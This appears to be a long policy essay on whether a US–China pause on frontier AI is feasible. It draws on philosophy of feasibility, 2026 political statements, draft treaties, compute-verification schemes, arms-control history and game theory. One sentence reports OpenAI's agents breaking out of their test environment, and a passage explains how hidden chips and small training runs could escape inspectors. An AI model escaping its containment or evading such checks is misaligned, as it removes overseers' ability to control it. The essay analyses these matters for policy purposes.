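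Feasibility also depends on the date. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese, but she can enrol in a class now and become able to speak it later. Similarly, a government that cannot verify a pause this year may be able to fund research that would let it do so in three years. Much of what Carlsmith calls building the brakes is work of this kind. Every country could also take steps today that would lead to a carbon-neutral world if all the others took them too, but Lawford-Smith won't call that outcome feasible on those grounds alone, because getting everyone to take the steps is most of the problem.

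### Cannot or will not

The argument against the joint duty is short:

1. States ought to pause together only if they can.
2. They cannot.
3. So it is not true that they ought to.

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, restate the general principle as "ought" implies "feasible". On this argument, if a pause is infeasible, governments have no duty to pause and so need no excuse for carrying on.

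The political philosopher David Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, grants that "ought" implies "can" but thinks people misuse the principle. He won't dance like a chicken during a lecture, he says, although he easily could. The fact that he won't doesn't show that he can't, and the same goes for a society that will never meet some standard of justice. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, the 2026 forum post, infers "can't" from "won't" when it concludes that a pause is almost certainly impossible because no rational actor would choose one.

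Even if the unwillingness runs too deep for anyone to overcome, it need not amount to inability. *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (Estlund 2011) discusses a man called Bill who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road. Bill has no phobia or illness, but he is so selfish that he can't bring himself to dispose of it properly. On Estlund's test, a person is able to do something when they would tend to succeed if they tried and didn't give up. Bill would, so he is able to dispose of his rubbish properly, and it would be silly for him to plead that his selfishness releases him from the duty.

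Estlund then imagines a queue behind Bill. Nina makes the same plea, then Kim, and each gets the same answer, as would everyone else if all of humanity were in the queue. Otherwise, Estlund points out, people could get rid of the duty not to be cruel by showing that cruelty is part of human nature. Similarly, if one head of state can't escape a duty to pause by being too ambitious to give up the AI race, a second head of state with the same ambition can't either.

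The comparison with Bill is a bit unfair to governments. A president who won't stop because a hostile rival would overtake the country isn't being lazy. Estlund leaves room for this, since he grants for the sake of argument that a duty can't be unreasonably demanding. But this defence requires showing that the reluctance is reasonable, not just that everyone feels it. The defence may well succeed for a unilateral pause. It is weaker against the joint duty, because each country would stop only if the other did too. Each would still give up the chance of winning and risk the other cheating, so how reasonable it is to refuse depends largely on how well each can check that the other has stopped.

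Fear can also excuse a failure without cancelling the duty. Estlund imagines someone who could save several lives only by walking out on a glass bridge thousands of feet above a canyon, and who can't bring himself to do it. Most people would blame him less, but the reasons for crossing remain. The excuse looks much weaker if he would have crossed to save a cat. A government that would admit foreign inspectors to win a trade deal, but not to reduce a danger to everybody, would have a similarly weak excuse.

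Not everyone accepts this test of ability. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a phobia of jellyfish that he can't even try to save someone drowning among harmless ones. He would succeed if he tried, but many people would say that he can't save them. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* raises a related objection, that definitions which assume people try will miss whatever prevents them from trying. The philosopher David Wiens counts people's capacity for motivation among the resources that determine what is feasible, along with money and technology. If Wiens is right, a lack of political will can make a pause infeasible, just as a lack of money can make a building project infeasible. Estlund replies that people who can't bring themselves to do something may still be able to do it.

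Estlund has the better case about governments. It is hard to argue someone out of a phobia, but governments quite often change their minds about arms control, trade and war. In the more difficult cases, feasibility depends on who is supposed to act. A president might try as hard as possible to ratify a treaty and fail because fewer than two-thirds of senators will vote for it. The president is then unable to ratify it, but the United States is able to, because the Senate is part of the United States.

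### What "ought" is for

Someone could also reject the principle that "ought" implies "feasible". In *Does “Ought” Imply “Feasible”?*, Southwood describes a money-minded country called Pecunia, where progressive taxation to help the poor is infeasible because most of the middle class can't bring themselves to work as hard for less. Saying that the Pecunians ought to help the poor in this way seems unworldly, but denying it seems to excuse them too easily. Southwood thinks both reactions are right, because people use "ought" for more than one purpose.

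Southwood uses "feasible" more strictly than Estlund uses "able". An action is feasible only if the agent can decide on it, start trying and keep trying. "Ought" implies "feasible" when someone is deliberating, because she wants to settle what to do and there is no use in settling on something she can't bring herself to do. The implication doesn't hold when someone is criticising Bill, because she wants to hold him to account and can do so whether or not he can bring himself to change.

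Southwood rejects a more obvious way to divide up "ought", between judging what would be good and telling people what to do. It would be good if the Pecunians helped the poor, but that alone doesn't mean they do wrong by refusing. He borrows the example of Luckless Larry, who has fallen ill and lost his job, and whose wife has left him. In one sense Larry ought to win the lottery, but he does nothing wrong by losing. The evaluative claim about a pause also accuses nobody. Someone who believes in the joint duty usually thinks the governments are at fault, and needs the "ought" of criticism to say so.

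Advice can change what someone does even when their own deliberation wouldn't. In another version of the story, Bill would go on dumping his rubbish if he deliberated alone, but would stop if the right person told him to. Stopping is infeasible for him in Southwood's sense, but telling him to stop is still good advice. Similarly, a government that wouldn't decide to pause when it deliberates alone might do so if enough people it respects said that it should. Critics therefore can't show that a call for a pause is mistaken just by showing that no government would choose one unprompted.

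Southwood leaves open whether criticism has conditions of its own. One possible condition is that the agent could earlier have taken steps that would make the action feasible now. Southwood also imagines having someone's prized first edition of Newton's *Principia* and deliberately burning it. He can no longer return the book, but that hardly excuses him. A government that had years to develop ways of verifying a pause, and chose not to, would have little reason to complain that nobody can verify one.

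### When nobody can do it alone

Bill can deal with his rubbish by himself, but an international pause needs at least two governments, and neither can make the other comply. If Washington tried to bring one about and never gave up, it might still fail because Beijing refused, so by Estlund's test Washington may be unable to do it. The same is true of Beijing. The world as a whole could pause, but it isn't an agent and has no way of deciding to. A critic of the joint duty can therefore accept everything Estlund says about Bill and still argue that no one is able to bring about an international pause.

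Lawford-Smith's account supports much of this. She asks whether it is feasible to pick all the grapes in a vineyard before they go bad. One person can't do it, but a fruit-pickers' union can, because it has a procedure for making decisions and coordinating its members. A crowd with one willing picker and many unwilling ones can't do it either, and she doesn't count an unorganised crowd as an agent at all. Southwood quotes Estlund's principle that a group can meet a standard only if its members are able to do whatever the standard requires of each of them. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because two governments might each be able to do their part and still be unable to work together.

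Estlund has a case that fits this problem better than the case of Bill. A patient will die unless one surgeon, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches up the wound. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the death will be agonising. Each surgeon will go golfing whatever the other does. Somebody seems to have wronged the patient. But Slice is right not to cut when nobody will stitch, and Patch has no wound to stitch, so there appears to be a wrong that nobody committed.

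Estlund accepts that odd result. He proposes that there are "plural requirements", which do not belong to any agent. Applied to a pause, a plural requirement would have three parts:

- if the United States stops, China has a duty to stop
- if China stops, the United States has a duty to stop
- it ought to be the case that both stop.

The two conditional duties would not be enough on their own, because both countries satisfy them when neither stops. Estlund adds the final part to capture the sense that they ought to act. He admits that he hasn't yet defined this "ought", and says only that it is neither a duty on an agent nor itself a plural requirement. A critic can fairly suspect that it is the evaluative claim again. If so, the joint duty means only that a pause would be best and that each country must stop if the other does, so neither breaks a duty while both carry on.

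Most people who say that governments ought to pause mean something harsher than that, and they have a point. Slice may be right not to cut, but he is wrong to go golfing whatever Patch does. He could telephone Patch and offer to cut if Patch will stitch. He can do that alone, so the principle that "ought" implies "can" does not excuse him. Lawford-Smith observes that individuals can sometimes form a group that can act, provided at least one other person is willing. She also discusses people so unreliable that others plan around them. They may have no duty to take part in a joint project, but they may be to blame for becoming unreliable and may have other duties as a result. Similarly, a government that vows never to stop, whatever its rivals do, may give them a good reason not to stop either, but it is still responsible for the vow.

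This leaves each government with duties it can carry out alone. It can be ready to stop if the other does, say so credibly, and help develop the checks a joint pause would need. These duties demand much less than pausing, but a government can already fail to meet them.

The objection that nobody can act is also weaker for two governments than for the whole world. All the world's states together are a bit like the crowd at the vineyard, but the United States and China have embassies and decades of experience negotiating with each other, so either can make an offer and the other can accept it. Although this doesn't make them one agent, it is an exaggeration to say that nobody can act.

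Southwood doubts that feasibility in politics always depends on what some agent can do. He suggests that democracy might be feasible in Equatorial Guinea even if no person or group could bring it about, because its institutions might evolve gradually. Restraint on AI could also grow out of company rules, national laws and narrow agreements that nobody planned as a whole. A slowdown seems more likely than a full halt to come about this way.

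### From a duty to a proposal

The argument from "ought implies can" therefore threatens only the joint duty, and even there it leaves each government with something to do. But the joint duty also settles less than its supporters might hope because, as Estlund points out, a duty to do two things together doesn't imply a duty to do one without the other. Steak sauce, similarly, may be good with steak but no use without it. Estlund also discusses Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. Because he will never write it if he accepts, many people conclude that he ought to decline, though Estlund takes no side on that.

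In the same way, the United States and China might have a duty to sign a treaty and keep it, even if they would do better not to sign one they were going to break. A duty to stop together also doesn't imply that either should stop alone. But "ought implies can" doesn't rule out a duty to stop alone, since a company or a government can stop its own work. The doubt is whether stopping alone would do any good.

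The advocacy claim also survives, because campaigners can call for a pause whether or not governments can deliver one. But Estlund offers them little support. He is defending principles of justice, and says that a proposal for new institutions is worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. A call for a treaty is such a proposal, so its chances of success matter.

Lawford-Smith's sliding scale is more useful here than a pass-or-fail test. She weighs feasibility alongside considerations such as how good the outcome would be and how risky it is to pursue. An outcome with low feasibility may be worth pursuing if it would be good enough, but one with no chance at all never is.

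Consider again the pressure group with a 0.3 per cent chance of bringing about a three-year pause. Suppose that research during the pause would halve the risk of human extinction every year, cutting it from 20 per cent to 2.5 per cent. On average, the campaign would then lower the risk by about 0.05 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving about 4 million lives in a world of 8 billion people. But the campaign has a 99.7 per cent chance of failing, and if failure raised the risk by 0.06 percentage points, the group would on average do more harm than good.

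## How far out of reach an international pause is

That example used invented odds, and nobody can measure the real ones. But the claim that a pause is infeasible is factual, and there is a fair amount of evidence about it. Officials in Washington and Beijing have said what they want, engineers have worked out what inspectors could check, and we can compare earlier claims that some agreement was impossible with what happened.

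### What Washington and Beijing want

American officials responded to Amodei's September essay mostly by talking about China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the companies should be accountable for what they build, but that America had to stay ahead. Qi (2026) reported both remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, written for the state-backed *Global Times*, and cited Chinese experts who think Americans on both sides of the argument want to hold China back.

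President Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). On the same day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". But that weekend China's minister of state security had published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, as Rao (2026) noted in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

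Chinese experts gave a fuller answer at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, which the South China Morning Post covered. Gao Wen, a member of the national committee that advises on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount," according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026). *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the rest of the discussion. Gong Ke, who runs an institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace instead of a few chief executives. He proposed regulating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety rules and plenty of room to innovate. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University sounded more worried, warning that companies might not know in advance when one of their models would exceed the limits they had set for it. None of the three speaks for the government, but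 people like them advise it.

Some of these refusals would be easier to overcome than others. Johnson objects to losing the lead to China, which is a reason not to stop alone but a much weaker reason to reject an agreement that stops China too. Many of the Chinese complaints are about the terms on offer. Amodei asked for a slowdown and an end to chip sales to China in the same essay, which helps explain why an editorial quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) called it a "Cold War playbook". An offer that treated both countries alike might get a better reception.

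Better terms wouldn't remove Gao's objection, because he thinks development matters more than the concerns people raise about it, and they wouldn't remove Trump's either. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to work together on its security risks and keep it under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). But Gao would accept one restriction, on systems that can go beyond their original design or change their own objectives. Such systems are close to what supporters of a pause fear, and a government that took this restriction seriously might end up restricting much of frontier AI.

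### Signs of movement

When Xi visited Washington in September, the US and China at least agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term AI, and the Chinese call it the AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments", and Trump planned to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", as Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

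Bessent expected that by November the two sides would compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Comparing methods would be more useful to a future pause than the alert channel, since inspectors need to agree on what counts as a dangerous model. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

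Two countries can warn each other about accidents while racing as fast as they can, so such contacts are only weak evidence that a pause is near. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before signing their first treaty to limit nuclear tests, so modest contacts don't rule out a larger agreement soon afterwards.

The companies have also shown that they will slow down a little. By Faisal's account, Anthropic put off the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues, and Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down "at a real competitive cost". A few weeks is far less than the several years that Carlsmith has in mind. The polls that PauseAI cites are also encouraging, but they matter only if politicians expect to lose votes over the issue, and Xi does not face elections.

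Neither the American nor the Chinese government currently wants a pause, and nothing they have agreed to commits either one to slowing down. Part of the American refusal, and perhaps part of the Chinese one, depends on what each government expects the other to do, and that part could change quickly.

### Two designs for stopping

If both governments did change their minds, they could work from existing draft treaties. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

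The treaty would limit the arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training with between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller amounts would require neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of arithmetic. For the second reason, they would also ban some research into algorithms, along with research that would make the treaty harder to verify.

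They acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, investors would lose money, and the treaty would open some new routes to authoritarian control. They also say that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist yet, and they set out stages by which governments could work up to it. The treaty's length is another problem, because a 20-year ban would have only about a 1 per cent chance of lasting if the chance of withdrawal were 20 per cent a year, as imagined earlier.

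The other detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July. In it, the American and Chinese governments make a deal, with each able to verify what the other is doing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Plan A is closer to a slowdown than a pause. Companies keep building AI, and the world even builds more computing power, but the governments hold back algorithmic improvements and require researchers to publish their ideas. In the online discussion of the plan, one reader said its authors expect the treaty to break down eventually. The hope is that alignment research will be ahead of the rest of AI by then. The scenario also sketches Plan S, a stricter alternative with a longer halt. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, said in the same discussion that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

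The authors call Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", and give something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. People could read that as an admission that the plan is infeasible, but on Lawford-Smith's measure, which assumes that the agents try, it points the other way. A deal of this kind can't happen unless both governments try, so the chance of success once they do must be at least as high as the overall chance, and is probably much higher. If there is a 25 per cent chance that both will try, for example, and a 10 per cent chance that the deal happens, then trying works 40 per cent of the time. (A full pause would demand more of both governments than Plan A does, so its odds are presumably worse.)

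### How inspectors would check

Neither government would take the other's word for it. MIRI's draft has the most explicit system of checks, which works roughly as follows.

1. **Find the existing chips.** Governments require owners to report them, follow sales records, watch for unusual electricity use and send inspectors to suspicious sites. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers look for the rest.
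2. **Follow new chips.** Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so inspectors can count the chips as they leave the factory.
3. **Gather the chips together.** Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful AI chip made by Nvidia, outside a monitored building. In 2025, 16 of them cost about $500,000.
4. **Watch what the chips do.** Inspectors on site check whether they are running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this.
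5. **Watch the researchers.** Inspectors interview scientists, and whistleblowers report banned work.

Inspectors are most likely to catch large training runs. Suppose an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, would occupy about 26,000 chips for three months. The chips would cost around $800 million at the 2025 price and use as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. A government might hide such a project, but many people would have to keep the secret, and satellites or power records could reveal it.

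A run at MIRI's actual limit would be far easier to hide. It would take about 260 of the same chips, which would cost $8 million, use as much electricity as 300 homes, and fit in an ordinary commercial building. The rule about 16 chips makes such a project illegal but doesn't help anyone find it. Chips sold before the treaty are a particular problem because nobody has kept a complete record of where they are.

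Inspectors in a monitored building would also have difficulty telling training from ordinary use. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and then reinforcing the approaches that worked. During the attempts, the chips do much the same work as when the model answers customers' questions. An inspector may need to examine the software closely to tell the two apart, and the software is what companies and armies least want to show.

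Research is even harder to check. A few people with a whiteboard can come up with a better algorithm and send it anywhere. Better algorithms also weaken the limits on chips, because they reduce the compute needed for a given result. If they cut that compute by two-thirds every year, what now takes 26,000 chips would take 260 in a little over four years. If the ban on research slowed the cut to a third each year, the same change would take about 11 years. A pause of three or four years could therefore work with fairly weak control of research, whereas MIRI's pause of several decades would need very strong control.

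The argument about Plan A was largely about this point. One critic expected researchers to discover an algorithm efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted strict limits on publishing, like those America has long applied to military radar. A defender thought that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute, so limiting experiments would slow that progress too. Kokotajlo was open to tougher controls if there was the political will for them, but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant noted that if both governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret, and only fear of the result would hold them back.

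How good the checks need to be depends partly on how fast a cheat could do something dangerous. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, plans its inspections around the time a country would need to turn nuclear material into a bomb. It aims to detect missing plutonium within about a month but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which takes longer to make into a weapon. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI. If a secret project needed two years, inspectors with an even chance of finding it each year would catch it in time three times out of four. If it needed six months, they would usually be too late.

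Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would be technically good enough if governments adopted it in 2025. That is plausible for large training runs, if governments are willing and inspectors are on site. For small runs and research, the treaty would depend heavily on people reporting their colleagues. Governments might or might not exploit these gaps to cheat, but the gaps would make it harder for them to trust the deal in the first place.

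### Will and means over time

The political obstacle to a pause could shrink while the technical one grows. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, treats a ban on AI research as one of four ways humanity might survive. The other three are a scientific barrier that stops AI from becoming extremely powerful, powerful AI whose goals don't lead it to destroy us, and reliable ways of spotting and disabling AI that would. The exchange about the paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI* discusses accidents and job losses as events that might make a ban politically possible.

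To bring about a pause, an accident would have to be bad enough to frighten both the American and Chinese governments, but not so bad that nobody could recover from it. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July, and two months later America and China agreed on an alert channel. The break-out may not have led to that agreement, and it did not persuade either government to pause. A worse accident might, but it could also speed up the race by persuading a government that AI makes a good weapon or that only its rival's AI is dangerous.

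Job losses would directly affect many more people than accidents would. Scher and colleagues point out that someone could support a halt because of unemployment without believing that AI might take over. But people who have lost their jobs would mostly want limits on how employers use AI, or money to live on, and a government could provide either while companies continued to train stronger models. Job losses would also fall unevenly, and a country losing fewer jobs than its rival might be willing to continue. Accidents therefore look more likely to produce a pause, although unemployment could make voters more willing to accept one.

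A pause may become harder to carry out over time. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Powerful chips could spread to many more places, algorithms could keep improving, or a company could release a catastrophically dangerous model. Such a release would be especially hard to undo if people could download the model, because governments could not collect every copy, even under a treaty. Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, thinks we may be unable to tell when we have passed the point of no return, and recommends that governments act early, while keeping the option open is still fairly easy.

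Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that both governments become willing to pause and a 15 per cent chance that a pause becomes impossible to carry out. The chance that they become willing while a pause is still possible would be about 40 per cent. If early preparation, such as a register of chips, halved the yearly chance of losing the ability to pause, that figure would rise to about 57 per cent, even if the preparation made neither government more willing.

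On the other hand, waiting for an accident may be a poor strategy, since whatever makes AI frightening enough to stop may also make it too widespread or too capable to stop. It's hard to know how much weight to give this worry. The largest training runs still need enormous data centres, which suggests there is some time left. But AI is doing more and more of the research on algorithms, so past rates of improvement may not be a good guide to how much time remains.

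### Agreements that people thought impossible

Some predictions that arms control and environmental treaties would fail were wrong, but people arguing for a treaty tend to leave out the predictions of failure that were correct.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began serious talks on a nuclear test ban in 1958 and stopped testing while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and soon set off the largest bomb in history. The talks stalled over inspections, because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. A treaty might well have seemed hopeless. Then the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the countries close to war, and the following July negotiators in Moscow finished a treaty in under two weeks by leaving out underground tests, which they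 couldn't verify.

People who thought a nuclear test treaty was impossible were proved wrong in 1963, but a complete ban remained out of reach for another three decades. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after 1963 than before. An AI treaty could likewise cover large training runs and leave out research, but developers would then put more effort into research. Underground testing at least kept fallout out of the air, whereas more research could produce better algorithms and bring the main danger closer.

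**The spread of nuclear weapons.** President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear power and a vague promise that countries with the bomb would disarm. South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built. The system has had failures, including North Korea, which joined, left and then tested a weapon.

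The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that countries can hold back from a powerful technology for decades. However, the treaty let the five leading nuclear powers keep their weapons, while an AI pause would require the two leading countries to stop first. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for how Washington and Beijing might bring everyone else into a pause than for how they would agree to one themselves. Uranium is also easier to control than software, because software can be copied.

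An earlier nuclear proposal resembles MIRI's treaty more closely. In 1946, when only America had the bomb, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. America would give up its weapons once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted America to disarm first, and objected to inspections and to punishments it could not veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Anyone who had called the plan infeasible would have been right, even though many people at the time understood what was at stake.

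The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 shows why signatures are a poor measure of whether an international agreement is feasible. Outlawing war had sounded utopian, yet over 60 countries eventually joined the pact and renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The US Senate approved it by 85 votes to one. But the pact had no inspectors or penalties. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and by 1939 several of the countries that had signed the pact were at war with each other. *The Internationalists* (2017), by Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, argues that the pact still did much to make conquest illegal, and prosecutors relied on it at Nuremberg. But an AI pause that took 20 years to influence behaviour would come much too late. Politicians who wanted to seem concerned about AI without giving anything up could probably get a similar agreement signed fairly easily.

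**CFCs.** The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed the science for years. Richard Benedick, America's chief negotiator, later recalled that most observers had thought an international agreement to control the gases impossible. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later strengthened it to ban CFCs almost completely. Every country in the United Nations has joined. When someone broke the rules in the 2010s, scientists noticed the extra gas in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China.

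The phase-out of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of an international agreement wrongly judged infeasible. Still, stopping CFC production was easier than stopping AI development would be. A handful of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. Atmospheric measurements could also reveal continued production, and no country could prevent them. AI chips come from a handful of companies too, which helps, but nobody sells a substitute for superintelligence, and secret training can't be detected in the atmosphere.

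In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments, which combined the DNA of different organisms, in case they created a dangerous microbe. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied, even though nobody could enforce the request and the experiments were among the most exciting in science. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules under which most of the work could resume.

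That pause lasted less than a year. The field was small and mostly publicly funded, and biologists who defied the request risked their reputations and grants. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, have investors to satisfy and have spent enormous sums on data centres. The case suggests that a short pause among experts who know each other can work without a treaty. It gives more reason to hope for a temporary agreement between companies than for a treaty between rival states.

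These examples could mislead because some cases are easier to remember than others. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), a survey of the history of technological restraint, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that such restraint is more common than we think. Abandoned technologies leave less behind than those that were built, so history seems to show that people always build whatever they can. Maas's point is a good reply to the claim that no one has ever held back from a useful technology. But some abandoned technologies were too expensive or didn't work very well, so giving them up took little restraint. Those cases are weak precedents for pausing frontier AI, which works, makes money and has military uses.

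An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear treaties because it would involve companies as well as countries. That may exaggerate the difficulty, since governments can order their own companies to stop. The companies' influence over those governments is a bigger obstacle than the number of companies.

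People have tended to conclude too quickly that governments will never accept an agreement they currently refuse. Governments changed their position quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and more gradually over CFCs. Pessimists were more accurate when they pointed to a specific activity that nobody could verify, such as underground nuclear tests, or to a deal that required one rival to trust the other for years, such as the Baruch Plan. A comprehensive AI pause has both problems, because it would cover activity that nobody can verify and require rivals to trust each other for years.

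### How infeasible, for whom and until when

The claim that a pause is infeasible covers several tasks, some much harder than others.

| Task | For whom | How feasible in late 2026 | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering every country to stop | Any existing institution | Infeasible | A new world authority, which neither government wants |
| Securing a US–China pause by the end of 2027 | Either government acting alone | Very unlikely | An offer from the other side, new leaders or a serious accident |
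| Starting a pause of a few years | Both governments, if they tried | Feasible but difficult | Preparation would help, and delay would probably hurt |
| Checking large training runs | Both governments together | Probably feasible with inspectors on site | Better algorithms, hidden chips |
| Checking small runs and research | Both governments together | Infeasible to a high standard | Monitoring built into chips might help with small runs |
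| Keeping a full pause going for decades | Several generations of leaders | Very unlikely | Lasting agreement about the danger, and much better control of research |

No existing institution can impose a pause, and that is likely to remain true. The claim that the leading states will not agree to one is a forecast, good for the next year but weaker for the next five, when a frightening accident or a change of leadership could alter what both governments want. Plan A gives its own proposal a 5 to 20 per cent chance, which seems about right for some serious joint restraint but rather high for a complete halt.

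Even if governments were willing to pause, they would not yet be ready to verify it fully. If Trump and Xi decided tomorrow to pause, they could order the largest companies to halt their biggest training runs within days, and each could probably see whether activity at the other's best-known data centres had dropped. They could not yet be confident that no training was continuing elsewhere. Finding hidden chips, training inspectors and agreeing on what they may inspect could take a year or more. Governments could start that work now without agreeing to pause.

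## Whether states would keep to a pause that nobody can enforce

No existing institution can order the United States and China to pause AI development, but some arrangements last without anyone to enforce them. French drivers keep to the right mainly because other drivers do, and most would still do so if the police went on strike. An AI pause could last for a similar reason if each government preferred to pause when it expected the other to do the same.

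### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who think a pause would collapse usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Police question two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year in prison. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five. Confessing is better for each suspect whatever the other does, because it turns one year into none, or ten years into five. So both confess and serve five years, although they could have served one. A promise to stay silent wouldn't help, since each would gain by breaking it.

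The stag hunt comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if both wait for it, or either can catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter who expects the other to wait should wait too. But if he expects the other to chase a hare, he should chase one too, or he will go home with nothing. Both waiting and both chasing hares are equilibria, meaning that neither hunter could do better by changing only his own choice. Nobody has to punish deserters for the hunt to work, as long as each hunter is fairly sure the other will wait.

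An ordinary arms race looks like a prisoner's dilemma, since a country often gains from having more weapons whether or not its rival disarms. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, describes the AI race in the same terms. Carlsmith thinks this label may make things look worse than they are. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, points out that a missile mainly endangers the enemy, whereas a superintelligence that escapes control also endangers the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued that the usual reasons for racing count against racing. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race threatens survival by making a great-power war and a loss of control more likely.

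### A worked example

Carlsmith imagines two rival countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world that follows. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and otherwise the rival shapes the world. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10 per cent, and otherwise the result is somewhere between the worlds the two countries would shape.

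Suppose a government scores a world led by its own country as 1, a world led by its rival as v, and extinction as 0. A shared outcome scores the average, (1 + v)/2. If the rival holds back, rushing has an expected score of 0.5 and holding back has one of 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Holding back is better if v is more than about 0.11, so a government that expected its rival to keep to the pause would do the same without enforcement, unless it thought a world led by the rival was less than about a ninth as good as one led by itself. Below that point the example is usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer a joint pause to a joint race but each would rush.

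If the rival rushes, the answer changes. Suppose that when both rush, each is equally likely to be first, and that v is 0.5. Your scores are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt. A government that holds back gains 0.175 if its rival does the same and loses 0.15 if the rival doesn't, so it does better to hold back if it is at least about 46 per cent confident that the rival will. A government that dislikes its rival more needs more confidence, about 84 per cent if v is 0.2. These figures illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of the real risks or of how any government values the outcomes.

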